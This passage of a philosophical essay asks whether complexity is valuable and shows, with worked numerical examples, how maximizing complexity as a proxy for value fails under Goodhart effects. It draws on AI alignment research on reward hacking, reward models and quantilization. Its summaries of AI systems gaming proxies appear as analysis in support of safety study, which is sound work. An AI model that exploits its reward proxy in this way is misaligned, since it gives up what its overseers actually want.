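| One happy life | 100 | 100 |
| The happy life and an exact duplicate | about 100 | 200 |
| The happy life and a different, miserable life | 105 | 200 |

Under the global goal, the second happy life adds almost nothing, and the miserable life is a slightly better addition because it is different. It would also matter very little if the duplicate died, as long as the original survived. Most people would say that a second happy life matters about as much as the first. In *The Ideal*, Moore says it is "greatly better" for two admirable people to exist than one, though he isn't discussing exact copies.

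It may become possible to copy minds. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* considers minds that people could mass-produce on computers, and suggests that together they could gain vast benefits from relatively few resources. If the minds began as exact copies, the global goal would give little weight to most of these benefits. The copies would soon have different experiences, but they would still share most of their depth.

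A defender's best reply is to adopt the additive goal, which counts the second happy life in full. But this goal still gives the duplicate and the miserable life equal value, because it doesn't solve the sign problem. It also gives a thousand copies of one novel the same value as a thousand different novels of the same depth.

Another difficulty with the additive goal is that the sum of the depths depends on how one divides the world into components. Vidal and Delahaye suggest humans, countries, celestial bodies or galaxies. Identical twins on the same planet count roughly once if each planet is a component, but twice if each person is. The natural reason to count each person separately is that each has a life that can go well or badly, which is a good reason but one based on welfare rather than complexity.

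### What complexity could add to an experience

Sidgwick thought that nothing would be good in a world without consciousness and pleasure, and concluded that pleasure must be the only good. Moore rejected the inference. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, pleasure might be necessary for anything to be good, while other things still make the result better once pleasure is present. The same reasoning applies to Bostrom's empty society, which could show at most that complexity is worth nothing when nobody is there to experience it. Complexity may still improve an experience that somebody has.

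Moore's principle of organic unities allows for this, because a whole can be worth more than its parts are worth separately. Heathwood (2013), in *Organic Unities*, gives the example of an ugly patch of colour that makes a whole painting more beautiful. If two parts have values a and b on their own, the whole has the value

a + b + c

where c is what comes from combining the parts in a particular way.

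Suppose that a listener's enjoyment is worth 2 by itself and an unheard symphony is worth 0. When the listener hears and understands the symphony, the combination adds 8, so the whole is worth 10. If the orchestra instead holds a single note that the listener enjoys just as much, the whole may be worth only 2. These numbers are invented, but complexity could make a large difference to the value of an experience in this way while being worthless alone.

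Moore's example in *The Ideal* is Beethoven's Fifth Symphony. He thinks the emotion it arouses would have little value in someone who was conscious of none of the notes. Hearing every note wouldn't be enough either if the listener missed the melodic and harmonic relations between them. In this example, the listener has to perceive the structure for it to improve the experience.

One could also say that complexity has conditional value in this case. Heathwood reports that Kant thought happiness was good only in a person with a good will. Similarly, a symphony's complexity might be good for its own sake, but only if somebody hears and appreciates it. The 8 extra units would then belong to the symphony instead of the whole experience. Moore couldn't accept this, because he thought a thing's intrinsic value depends only on its intrinsic properties, and having an audience isn't one. But the total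 is 10 on either description, so the choice between them doesn't affect which experiences are better.

People may prefer intricate music only because they enjoy it more, in which case its complexity adds no further value. Testing this requires holding enjoyment fixed. Heathwood describes two lives with the same number of days, all equally good, but one life is varied and the other repeats a single day. Some philosophers think the varied life is better. Critics reply that variety usually prevents boredom, so people may be crediting variety itself with the value of its effects. A fair test would stipulate that the person in the repetitive life forgets each day overnight and is never bored. Many people would probably still choose the varied life, though less confidently.

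If the varied life is better, complexity at least contributes to value. If it is no better, complexity may be only an indicator of value or a necessary condition for it. Either way, the blockchain and Bostrom's society are evidence against the view that complexity is sufficient for value, and agony is the strongest evidence because people know from experience that it is bad. The duplicates refute only the global goal, since the additive goal can count both lives. Simple contentment shows at most that a good experience needn't be intricate. Intricacy could still make some experiences better.

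The complexity of a forest that nobody sees could still have a small final value. Hurka thinks there is an immense variety of at least initially plausible values and of ways to combine them, so complexity could contribute to experiences and also have a little value by itself. Someone who accepts both claims should care much more about complexity that people can take in. A fugue for four voices may reward a listener more than a tune for one, but if it had several hundred independent voices, almost nobody could follow any of them.

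## Selecting for complexity when it measures value imperfectly

Suppose a conservation fund can protect one of a thousand patches of forest and knows only a complexity score for each. If complexity is only a sign of value, or only one of several things that contribute to it, some patches will be more or less valuable than their scores suggest. The fund has to decide whether to choose the patch with the highest score anyway, and how valuable to expect that patch to be.

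### Value plus something else

The simplest model of this choice divides each score into two parts:

U = V + X

U is the complexity of a patch of forest, V is its value, and X is whatever makes it more or less complex without making it better or worse. Zero means average on all three scales, so a patch with V = 0 has average value rather than none. Someone who thinks complexity is value itself will deny that X includes anything beyond measurement error.

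A patch with a very high score probably has a lot of value, but it probably also has a lot of X. Selecting for a proxy also selects for the part of it that is not value, an effect Scott Garrabrant named "regressional Goodhart" in 2017. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) say in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* that this effect "cannot be avoided", because any inexact measure diverges from the goal among the highest scores.

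To work out how much of a high score is value, assume that V and X are independent and that both follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of zero. The fund can predict V by taking some fixed fraction b of U. Its prediction is as good as possible when the remaining error, V − bU, has no correlation with U:

cov(V − bU, U) = var(V) − b × (var(V) + var(X)) = 0

The first term is var(V) because X is independent of V, so V varies together with U only through itself. Solving for b gives var(V) / (var(V) + var(X)). With normal variables, an error that has no correlation with U is also independent of U, so it averages zero at every score. The expected value of a patch with score U is therefore

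E[V | U] = U × var(V) / (var(V) + var(X))

*The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse* uses the case where both variances are 1, so on average half of any score is value. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution averages about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The standard deviation of U is √2, or about 1.41, so the top score should be near 4.6 and the value of that patch near 2.3. The table compares this value with what the fund would get if it could see V directly.

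| Patches to choose from | Highest complexity score | Expected value of that patch | Expected value of the best patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

The fund gets less value than it would if it could see V, and the shortfall grows as it chooses from more patches. But the value it gets also grows, from 2.3 to 3.4, and no patch with a lower score has a higher expected value. So it still makes sense to choose the most complex patch, as long as the fund is choosing among existing forests and the relation between complexity and value is the same at every score.

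The conclusion doesn't depend on V and X being independent. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, let them vary together with covariance c, and the fraction becomes

(var(V) + c) / (var(V) + var(X) + 2c)

The numerator of this fraction is the covariance of complexity with value. It is negative only if more complex things were already worse on average, in which case nobody would have taken complexity as a sign of value. So if complexity and value are jointly normal, any positive correlation between them means that more complex things have higher expected value.

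### The optimizer's curse

A fund that mistook the score of 4.6 for the value of its forest would be disappointed by 2.3 on average. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) studies this kind of disappointment in business and policy decisions. In its example, quoted in the entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so the option with the highest estimate falls short of it by 0.85 on average.

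Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting the estimates before choosing, which they call "disciplined skepticism". In the forest example this means halving every score, which doesn't change the order of the patches. The order can change if some scores are less reliable than others. Suppose V has a variance of 1. One patch scores 4 by a crude method with an error variance of 3, and another scores 3 by a careful method with an error variance of 0.5. The expected value is 4 × 1/4 = 1 for the first patch and 3 × 1/1.5 = 2 for the second, so the patch with the lower complexity score is the better choice.

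The phrase "the tails come apart" describes the same effect in terms of rank. A patch with a value of 2.3 would rank about 11th in value out of a thousand, and one with a value of 3.4 about 300th out of a million, so the most complex patch is rarely the most valuable, though it is still very good. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved that with normal variables, the correlation between measure and goal falls towards zero among the very highest scores, though extremely slowly. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this outcome "benign" because the goal still keeps improving.

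### Heavy tails

If two strangers' heights add up to four metres, both are probably tall, but if their fortunes add up to four billion dollars, one is probably a billionaire and the other has ordinary savings. This is because the two distributions have different tails, with extreme cases becoming rare much faster for height than for wealth. In a normal distribution, fewer than one in a hundred of the cases at least 4 standard deviations above the mean are also at least 5 above it. Wealth behaves more like a power law. If the chance of exceeding x is 1/x³, about half of the cases above 4 are also above 5, and 97 percent of the cases above 100 are also above 101.

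A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the largest of n draws grows roughly as (log n)^(1/θ), where θ is 2 for a normal distribution, 1 for an exponential one and less than 1 for heavier tails. Going from a thousand patches to a million doubles log n, so the largest value grows by a factor of about 1.4 if θ is 2, but by a factor of 4 if θ is ½. If V has a normal tail and X a heavy one, X will eventually account for nearly all of the highest scores as n grows.

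A small example shows the effect on value. Half of the patches now have V = 1 and half have V = 0, so a patch picked at random is worth 0.5 on average. X is independent of V. In one case, X is normally distributed with variance 1. In the other, X is always at least 1 and exceeds x with probability 1/x³.

| Patches selected by complexity | Expected value, normal X | Expected value, power-law X |
|---|---|---|
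| All | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Top half | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Top 10% | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Top 1% | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.97 | 0.57 |
| Top one in a million | 0.99 | 0.51 |

With power-law error, complexity is the better guide at first but ends up almost useless. To reach a score of 10, a patch with V = 1 needs an X of 9, while a patch with V = 0 needs an X of 10. With normal error, the patch with V = 1 is about 15,000 times as likely to reach that score. With power-law error, it is only 1.37 times as likely, and for a score of 100 its advantage falls to 3 percent.

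Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that harder selection brings the expected value back to the average whenever four conditions hold:

1. V and X are independent.
2. V has a finite mean.
3. X is subexponential, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed. When the sum of two independent draws of X is enormous, it is almost always because one of them is enormous by itself.
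4. V has a much lighter tail than X. For some p greater than 1, t^p × P(V > t) / P(X > t) goes to zero as t grows.

The expected value of things that score at least t then approaches the ordinary mean of V as t goes to infinity. In the proof, each possible value v gets a weight equal to the chance that X supplies the rest of the score, P(X > t − v). The proof then divides the possible values into four ranges, using a boundary h that grows with t but much more slowly:

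- Values below −h are so rare that they hardly affect the average.
- Between −h and h, all values get nearly the same weight, because the tail of X is almost flat over such a short distance. Selection leaves their relative frequencies as they were.
- Between h and t − h, both V and X have to be unusually large. This is much less likely than an enormous X with an ordinary V.
- Above t − h, V reaches the threshold almost unaided, but its tail is so light that this is rarer still.

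Only the range from −h to h matters in the end, and it widens to take in practically the whole ordinary distribution of V.

The result that Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic leaves the fund no worse off than if it had picked a patch at random. The fund only loses the gain that milder selection would have brought. In their simulations, Kwa and colleagues picked the highest-scoring of up to 65,536 draws, and V usually had twice the standard deviation of X, so most ordinary differences in score reflected value. With normal error, V kept rising with more draws. In five of the six combinations with moderately heavy-tailed error, V began to fall after about 100 to 1,000 draws. When the error followed the extremely heavy-tailed Lévy distribution, selection hardly helped.

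Conversely, they proved that if the tail of X is lighter than any exponential and V has no upper limit, the expected value grows without limit as selection gets stricter. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reports that when both tails are heavy, selection remains useful if the goal has the heavier tail. This could support using complexity as an indicator, since value may be heavy-tailed too. A few scientific theories or works of art could be worth more than thousands of typical ones.

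*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) examines error that is independent of a value V with upper and lower limits. It found that a higher score never means a lower expected value, whatever the distribution of V, if and only if the error is log-concave, meaning that the logarithm of its density never bends upward. Normal error is log-concave, and selection drives value towards its maximum. Error with exponential tails is log-concave too, but value levels off between the average and the maximum. With any other error, a higher score can mean a lower expected value for some distributions of V.

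Even a high correlation between measure and goal gives little protection against heavy tails. El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a rough rule for how small a share of the candidates one can select before stricter selection may do harm. The limit is the top 49 percent at a correlation of 0.9 and the top 14 percent at 0.99. Selecting the top 1 percent safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995.

Nobody seems to have measured the tail of X for complexity, but researchers have studied reward models, which score an AI system's answers in place of a human judge. Kwa and colleagues tested two such models and found scores mostly consistent with light tails. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of a reward model and a task. In six, all involving programming problems, answers in the top eighth of the scores were worse than average. This suggests that such failures occur but are uncommon. It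 offers limited reassurance about complexity, because developers train reward models to match human judgements of quality, and complexity has not been fitted to value in this way.

### What X contains

The contents of X depend on how one measures complexity. For Kolmogorov complexity, X includes random noise and the decayed copies of self-copying DNA that fill an onion's genome. For logical depth, it includes the stored results of pointless calculations and the winning guesses in the Bitcoin blockchain. For the assembly index, it includes long molecules made of randomly chosen parts.

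Some of these sources could plausibly produce heavy tails. Self-copying DNA adds to a genome roughly in proportion to the amount already there, and when growth is random and proportional to size, it tends to produce a log-normal distribution, which is heavy-tailed. Genome sizes do vary enormously. Someone who chose among species by the amount of DNA would rightly prefer a pufferfish to a bacterium, but would also choose a small fern over a human.

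Easily produced structure would be less of a threat if its amount had a natural limit. Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded quantity cannot be strictly heavy-tailed, but they treat it as heavy-tailed in practice if it can get large enough and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it over its range. If X could never exceed 100 in the power-law example, any patch scoring above 100 would have to have V = 1. Selection would work again above that score, but only about one patch in 65 million scores that high. The top one in a million would still be worth only about 0.52.

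An object's Kolmogorov complexity can't be much greater than its size, so a million-bit file has a complexity of at most about a million bits. Noise reaches this limit and a recording of a symphony falls well below it, so choosing the most complex file of that size means choosing noise. The limit prevents a heavy tail, but it also means that V and X share the same million bits, so they are no longer independent.

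A file's size doesn't usefully limit its logical depth, because a short file can record the result of a very long calculation. By Bennett's slow growth law, however, nobody can make a deep object from scratch without a long computation. The depth of worthless objects is therefore limited roughly by how much computing people are willing to pay for, and this limit rises as computers get cheaper.

### When worthless things vary more

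Complexity probably varies more among worthless things than among valuable ones. Things without minds range from quartz to the results of a century of computing, while animals with minds all need fairly complex brains. If complexity does vary this way, X is not independent of V, and selecting hard for complexity can fail even when the distributions are normal.

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) analyses this situation for right and wrong answers from an AI system, but the mathematics applies equally to valuable and worthless things. Suppose that valuable things have a mean complexity of m₁ with standard deviation s₁, and worthless things have a lower mean, m₂, but a larger standard deviation, s₂. Choosing the most complex of n things helps at first, because valuable things are more complex on average. It stops helping at around

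n = exp((m₁ − m₂)² / (2(s₂ − s₁)²))

where the most complex worthless thing catches up with the most complex valuable one. If the means are 2 apart and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.5, this happens at roughly 3,000 things. If the worthless things have a standard deviation of 2, it happens at about 7. The formula gives only a rough scale, but it shows how strongly the result depends on the difference in spread, which nobody knows for complexity.

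Under this kind of dependence, selection can do worse than choosing at random. Gui and colleagues proved that if normally distributed error varies most at one level of value, extreme selection leads to that level, even if it is below average. In an example from El-Mhamdi and Hoang, the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of value, but its tail is heaviest for the worst outcomes. The expected value of what is selected then falls without limit as selection gets stricter. A lighter tail can also make the result worse. Majka and El-Mhamdi constructed a case in which selection pushes value towards its minimum, and does so faster when the error has a lighter tail.

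The fund could test its complexity score on forests whose value it already knows. A good result would justify using the score to choose among about as many forests as it tested, but not to pick one out of a million. Gui and colleagues show that a flaw affecting only the very highest scores is almost undetectable in a small sample. If the score misleads only for the most complex forest in every ten thousand, a random sample of a hundred has about a 1 percent chance of including such a forest.

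## Maximizing complexity beyond the conditions in which it tracked value

The conservation fund was choosing among forests, so it could test its score on forests. Someone who wants as much complexity as possible has no reason to consider only forests, or only things found in nature. The most complex possible things probably lie far outside the natural range, where nobody has checked whether complexity still goes with value.

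### Extremal Goodhart

The relation observed between a proxy and its target at ordinary levels of the proxy may not hold at extreme levels. Manheim and Garrabrant call this extremal Goodhart and describe two ways it can happen.

One is that people used a model that was too simple for the extremes. A straight line can fit ordinary cases very well if the terms that bend the curve are still tiny there. Suppose, for example, that the value of a piece of music with n independent voices were

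V = n − n²/200

Someone who had heard only pieces with one to five voices would find that V = 0.98n fits them all, with an error of less than 0.03. The line predicts a value of 196 for a piece with 200 voices, but the true formula gives zero. The formula is invented, but the curve for real music must bend somewhere, since listeners can follow only a limited number of voices at once.

The other way is a change of regime, in which people learn the right relation for the cases they observed, but a different one holds beyond them. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind, which varies with height in one way near the ground and in another above the atmospheric boundary layer, the lowest part of the atmosphere. For complexity, the regime could change when evolution and culture no longer supply the deepest objects. Deep objects up to that point mostly owe their logical depth to processes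 that also produced minds, but deeper ones may owe it to computers run only to produce depth.

More data would help with the first problem but not the second. Very precise judgements of pieces with up to five voices could reveal the slight bend in the curve, but no study of organisms, however precise, would show what computers can do.

### A limit that ordinary cases don't reveal

Garrabrant also gave a mathematical example, in which a boundary cuts off a normal distribution. Let complexity U and value V each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.8. The average value at any level of complexity is then 0.8U, so more complexity is always better on average. Now suppose that nothing can exist unless

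U² + V² ≤ 25

On a graph of U and V, every possible point lies within a circle of radius 5 centered at the origin. The line V = 0.8U meets the circle where 1.64U² = 25, which is at U = 3.9 and V = 3.1. Beyond that point, V can be at most √(25 − U²), which falls as U increases.

| Complexity U | Value predicted by 0.8U | Highest possible value | Average value inside the circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.6 | 4.6 | 1.6 |
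| 3.0 | 2.4 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| 3.9 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| 4.9 | 3.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 5.0 | 4.0 | 0 | 0 |

The average in the last column peaks at about 2.7, slightly before the line reaches the circle, because the circle already excludes some of the most valuable cases there.

A survey of several hundred things would show a correlation of about 0.8 and no sign of this limit, because the circle removes only about one point in 5,000 from the original distribution. Selecting existing things for their complexity would also take a long time to cause problems, since only about one thing in 14,000 lies past the peak and only about one in 140 million has a complexity above 4.5. But someone who could build things to order could go straight to U = 5, where value is zero.

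The shape of the boundary matters a lot. If complexity and value each had a separate ceiling of 5, the possible points would fill a square, and the most complex things would still have an average value of about 4. A circle assumes that complexity and value trade off against each other at the extremes, and whether they do depends on what it takes to produce them.

### Causal Goodhart

Evolution, learning and culture raised complexity in ways that also produced minds. A deliberate maximizer can use any method that raises complexity, including ones that produce no minds. This is causal Goodhart, in which raising a proxy fails to raise value because the method bypasses whatever linked the proxy to value.

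Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish cases by where someone intervenes. A person could act on a shared cause of complexity and value, such as by seeding a lifeless planet with bacteria and letting them evolve. This might eventually raise both, though the correlation between them could weaken because the remaining differences in complexity would have other sources. A person could also intervene between value and its sign. Minds write the books that make a library complex, but a machine that fills the shelves with text adds complexity without adding writers or readers. The most direct method is to manipulate the measure itself, like a teacher who changes the grades. Running a pointless calculation for a century and storing the results comes close to this, because it adds only logical depth.

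Mateusz's *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* traces all Goodhart failures to mistakes about how an intervention affects the thing people want. One of its examples is Alzheimer's disease. Researchers long suspected that the amyloid plaques in patients' brains help cause the disease, so they developed drugs against the plaques. If the plaques are only a symptom, removing them may not help.

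Mateusz also distinguishes three reasons for such mistakes: people may learn the wrong relation, the world may change after they learn the right one, or their own intervention may break it. A complexity maximizer could fail for the third reason even if every observation of nature was accurate.

### A budget for minds and computers

Suppose that energy can be spent on minds, where each unit produces 5 units of complexity and 1 of value, or on mindless computation, where each unit produces 6 units of complexity and no value. Someone who maximized complexity would spend all the energy on mindless computation and lose all the value that minds would have produced.

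Nature builds only minds. Where it has used 10 units of energy, complexity is 50 and value is 10, and where it has used 40, complexity is 200 and value is 40. Complexity is five times value in every such place, so the two are perfectly correlated. A maximizer then gets 100 units of energy to use.

| Energy for minds | Energy for computation | Complexity | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 500 | 100 |
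| 50 | 50 | 550 | 50 |
| 0 | 100 | 600 | 0 |

It devotes everything to computation, which raises complexity by 20 percent and eliminates all the value. The perfect correlation does not prevent this, because it holds only among things that nature builds. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) makes the same point formally about AI systems. A designer who knows only that a proxy correlates with the true goal under some reference behaviour cannot infer how the two relate for actions that the reference behaviour never includes.

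The loss would be just as complete if computation produced 5.01 units of complexity per unit of energy instead of 6. The maximizer would still abandon minds, for a 0.2 percent gain in complexity.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general result of this kind. In its model, several things matter and all of them draw on limited resources, but the proxy counts only some of them. If an optimizer settles at the highest possible proxy score, everything the proxy omits falls to its minimum. Otherwise, the optimizer could score higher by moving resources from something the proxy omits to something it counts.

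Complexity is a slightly different kind of proxy because it does count minds, but it gives computation more weight. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies proxies that count everything people care about but trade the parts off at the wrong rates. In one example, an AI system that manages a restaurant cares about both customer satisfaction and the number of meals served. Depending on how it weighs the two, it may serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely.

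Their theorem concerns the frontier, the set of outcomes in which nobody can get more of one good without giving up some of another. Maximizing some proxy of this kind will reduce value to a given level if and only if the frontier contains an outcome that bad. Suppose that computation has a value of 0.01 per unit, so that both uses of energy have some value. Every way of spending all 100 units is then on the frontier, including the one that maximizing complexity leads to, which spends everything on computation and has a total value of 1.

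### What the budget example assumes

The result depends most on the assumption that computation produces more complexity per unit of energy than minds do. If minds produced 7 units of complexity per unit of energy, the maximizer would build only minds and get the full 100 units of value. Nobody knows the real figures, and they surely depend on the measure. The assumption looks plausible for logical depth, because a computer can add running time without supporting anything that feels. It might be false for a measure that counted only the kind of organization found in brains.

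The example also assumes that the last unit of energy spent on computation yields as much complexity as the first. Suppose instead that c units of energy spent on computation yield

6c − 0.02c²

units of complexity. The next unit then yields 6 − 0.04c, which falls to 5 when c = 25. Beyond that point minds are the better source, so the maximizer spends 25 units on computation and 75 on minds. Complexity rises by only 2.5 percent and value falls by 25 percent. Diminishing returns therefore make the loss smaller without removing it.

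Value falls only if the two uses also compete for the same energy. If the computers ran on sunlight that no living thing could use, the minds would remain and value would stay at 100. Complexity would no longer measure value, but the only harm would be that someone who trusted the measure would believe the world had improved.

Finally, the example treats complexity as having no value of its own, but giving it some final value doesn't make it safe to maximize complexity alone. If complexity is one good among several and each unit of it is worth w, a unit of energy spent on minds is worth 1 + 5w in total, and a unit spent on computation is worth 6w. Computation is the better use only if w is greater than 1, which means that one unit of complexity is worth more than all the other value that a unit of energy spent on minds produces. If w is 0.1, the minds are worth 150 in total and the computers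 60.

### Pressure, options and building

Three things can vary when someone optimizes a proxy: how hard they optimize, how wide the range of options is, and whether they select existing things or build new ones. People often blame the first when a proxy fails.

The bounded-normal example varies only how strictly someone selects for complexity, while the set of possible things stays the same. Choosing the most complex of a thousand things works well, and problems arise only when selection is much stricter.

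In the budget example, it takes hardly any optimization pressure to lose all the value. A maximizer would lose it when choosing between just two plans, all minds or all computation, because one of them is a bad option. A fund that searched a million natural forests would be optimizing much harder, but it could still protect a living forest because its list has no such option.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a numerical example in which one rare option causes the harm. The example concerns answers from an AI system, but its numbers also fit a fund that scores plans by complexity. The plan types and scale here are illustrative.

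| Plan | Share of the plans people propose | Complexity score | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore a mixed forest | 49% | 0.62 | 0.9 |
| Plant a wood with few species | 49% | 0.48 | 0.6 |
| Run elaborate but mostly useless computers | 2% | 0.64 | 0.4 |

Across the plans people propose, the correlation between score and value is about 0.88. But the computer plan has the highest score and the lowest value.

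A fund can make the mistake merely by selecting computers that already exist. Manheim and Garrabrant would not count this as causal Goodhart, because selection alone does not change the causes of complexity. But someone who builds can produce things that were rare or absent before, in any quantity, and may use up resources that the valuable things needed.

Selecting for a trait can lead other people to build it. Manheim and Garrabrant recall the story, possibly a legend, that when British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, people began to breed cobras for the reward. If a fund announced that it would buy whatever land scored highest for complexity, owners might soon offer land they had altered to score well, and the fund would no longer be selecting from the natural range.

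Cross and colleagues proved that a proxy can agree with true value to any degree short of perfection and still have its maximum at the worst possible outcome. They construct one by adding a spike to the true value function at its lowest point. The spike is so thin that a random test would almost certainly miss it, but an unlimited optimizer will find it. They note that this shows such proxies exist, not that they are likely, and they expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned. Complexity, though, can be high where value is low without anyone adding a spike. The Bitcoin blockchain is probably deep and has little final value, and people could build far deeper records of pointless calculations.

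Not every proxy fails. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns of proxy failure but notes that harm depends on the measure, the available choices and the environment, and that stronger optimization doesn't always make results worse. Complexity is safest as a guide to value when the options occur naturally and few people have an incentive to change them.

### Preserving complex things

Vidal and Delahaye tell people to preserve organized complexity and to increase it. If complexity is only an indicator of value, preserving it is much safer than increasing it.

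Suppose a road has to go through either an old forest or a gravel pit. A planner who uses complexity as a guide will spare the forest, and this is probably right whether complexity is valuable in itself or only indicates value. The process that made the forest complex also produced birds, mammals and perhaps a good place to walk, and sparing the forest keeps them too. The planner only has to assume that complexity indicates value in old forests and gravel pits, which people have plenty of experience with. Someone who maximizes complexity has to assume that it also indicates value in things nobody has made yet.

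The slow growth law is another reason for caution, because a lost forest would be so slow to replace. A planner who replaces the forest with computers cannot change their mind when people know more about what made it valuable.

Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, explains when maximizing a proxy is worse than leaving things alone. In one of his examples, the only goods are happiness, x, and beauty, y. A world's value is x + y, neither can fall below zero, and limited resources impose the condition

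2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

The best possible world has about 3.32 each of happiness and beauty, for a total value of 6.64. Maximizing happiness alone produces about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. This lowers the world's value from 6 to 4.25 if it began with 3 of each, but raises it slightly, from 4 to 4.25, if it began with 2 of each.

Neth's condition for a loss, which he calls Actual Balance, is that the world now contains more than the minimum of something the proxy ignores, and that every possible world with only the minimum would be worse than the present one. The condition seems plausible if the proxy is a measure of complexity that ignores welfare. The world contains a good deal of welfare, and most people would think a world without any was worse, however complex it was. Someone who believes suffering outweighs happiness in the present world could disagree. Neth also emphasizes that his result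 concerns the long run. It doesn't show how soon the loss would begin, and maximizing the proxy may improve things for a while.

A preservation policy can also go wrong if it aims at a measure of complexity instead of the complex things. A government required to keep the total logical depth of its territory from falling could, in principle, record every organism in a forest in enough detail, store the data and fell the trees. The record would have much of the forest's depth, because copying is fast, but none of the forest's animals would be alive. Vidal and Delahaye allow people to replace a complex thing if they keep its function, as with old computers. But a forest has many functions, and if the lives of its animals are part of what matters about it, a data file doesn't preserve them.

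Preserving everything complex would also have drawbacks. It would protect the malaria parasite, and it would leave people with no reason to improve a simple but miserable place. A sensible planner would treat complexity as a reason to look carefully before destroying something, and would stop relying on it when there was better evidence about the thing's value.

### Limited optimization

Someone who wants more than preservation can still use complexity to choose among plans without always picking the highest-scoring one. One method is quantilization, which Jessica Taylor proposed for AI systems. *When to use quantilization* defines a q-quantilizer as an agent that takes a random action from the top fraction q of some base distribution, ranked by how well it expects each action to score. The base distribution might be the plans that experienced conservationists usually propose. If q is 0.1,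 the fund ranks those plans by complexity and picks one at random from the top tenth.

The forest, wood and computer plans show how this helps. Computers make up 2 percent of the proposals but score highest, so they are always in the top group. Mixed forests fill the rest of that group.

| How the fund chooses | Chance of choosing computers | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all proposals | 2% | 0.74 |
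| At random from the top half | 4% | 0.88 |
| At random from the top tenth | 20% | 0.80 |
| At random from the top twentieth | 40% | 0.70 |
| The highest score | 100% | 0.40 |

Choosing from the top half provides most of the benefit of the complexity score because it rules out all the poorer woods. Stricter selection mainly increases the chance of choosing the computers.

Choosing at random from the top tenth of the proposals offers protection because it can make any particular plan at most ten times as likely as it was before. The quantilizer can therefore cause, on average, at most ten times as much harm as the usual proposals would. According to *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Taylor proved this bound and the corresponding bound of a hundred times for the top 1 percent. A maximizer has no such limit, since it can turn a plan that people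 almost never propose into a certainty.

Quantilization keeps complexity useful as an indicator because it keeps the fund close to the natural range, where the indicator has worked before. It also relies on people's habits, which may reflect values that no score includes. For example, planners rarely propose a nature reserve without living things, even though they may forget to write down that requirement.

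Experiments with AI systems support the general idea of staying close to familiar behaviour. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) define a proxy as a measure that correlates with the true goal under some base policy, or ordinary way of behaving. In a traffic simulator, higher average speed correlates with shorter journeys when cars drive as people normally do. They trained AI systems to maximize proxies for controlling traffic, managing a pandemic, regulating blood glucose and answering users' questions. In each case the correlation broke down, and the result was worse than under the base policy. When they penalized the systems for departing too far from the base policy, the systems did better than it. They also proved that the stronger the initial correlation, the weaker the penalty can be.

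*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a more general argument for limited optimization, called Goldilocks' Law. It describes conditions under which an extremely capable agent that pursues a flawed goal causes a catastrophe, while a suitably constrained agent improves on the status quo. The prediction of catastrophe is less secure than the prediction of improvement, because the main theorem assumes that learning how good one outcome is gives no information about any other. The paper extends the theorem to cases where similar outcomes are equally good, but people can usually generalize more widely. Someone who knows that one lifeless data centre is worth little can guess the same of the next. The result about constrained agents is also limited, because it shows that a helpful proxy and a safe level of optimization exist but not how to find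 them.

Neth suggests the more flexible rule of stopping when things start to get worse. The fund would only need to notice whether value was rising or falling, not measure it exactly. This could work for a slow project such as replanting a valley, but it would work less well if the harm appeared late or if something else, such as a drought, hid the effect.

According to MIRI, quantilization does badly when an agent faces repeated decisions or when ordinary actions often have extremely good or bad results. In the example, a fund that chose from the top half 100 times would have about a 98 percent chance of picking the computers at least once. That would waste one grant if the choices were independent, but it could be disastrous if the first set of computers took over the rest of the budget.

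The choice of base distribution matters even more. A fund that draws on conservationists' proposals will mostly consider living landscapes. If it instead drew on all possible arrangements of the same atoms, nearly every candidate would be random noise, and so would nearly everything in the top tenth by Kolmogorov complexity.

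## What happens when real complexity measures are optimized

Researchers have deliberately increased some measures of complexity, on paper and in computer simulations. The most ambitious of these measures is integrated information, written Φ (phi), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi made the basis of a theory of consciousness in 2004. According to integrated information theory (IIT), Φ is the amount of consciousness a system has, not just a sign that the system is conscious.

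### Integrated information

IIT starts from features that Tononi thinks every experience has, such as being a single whole and differing from a vast number of other experiences the person could have had. He designed Φ to measure the corresponding features of a physical system.

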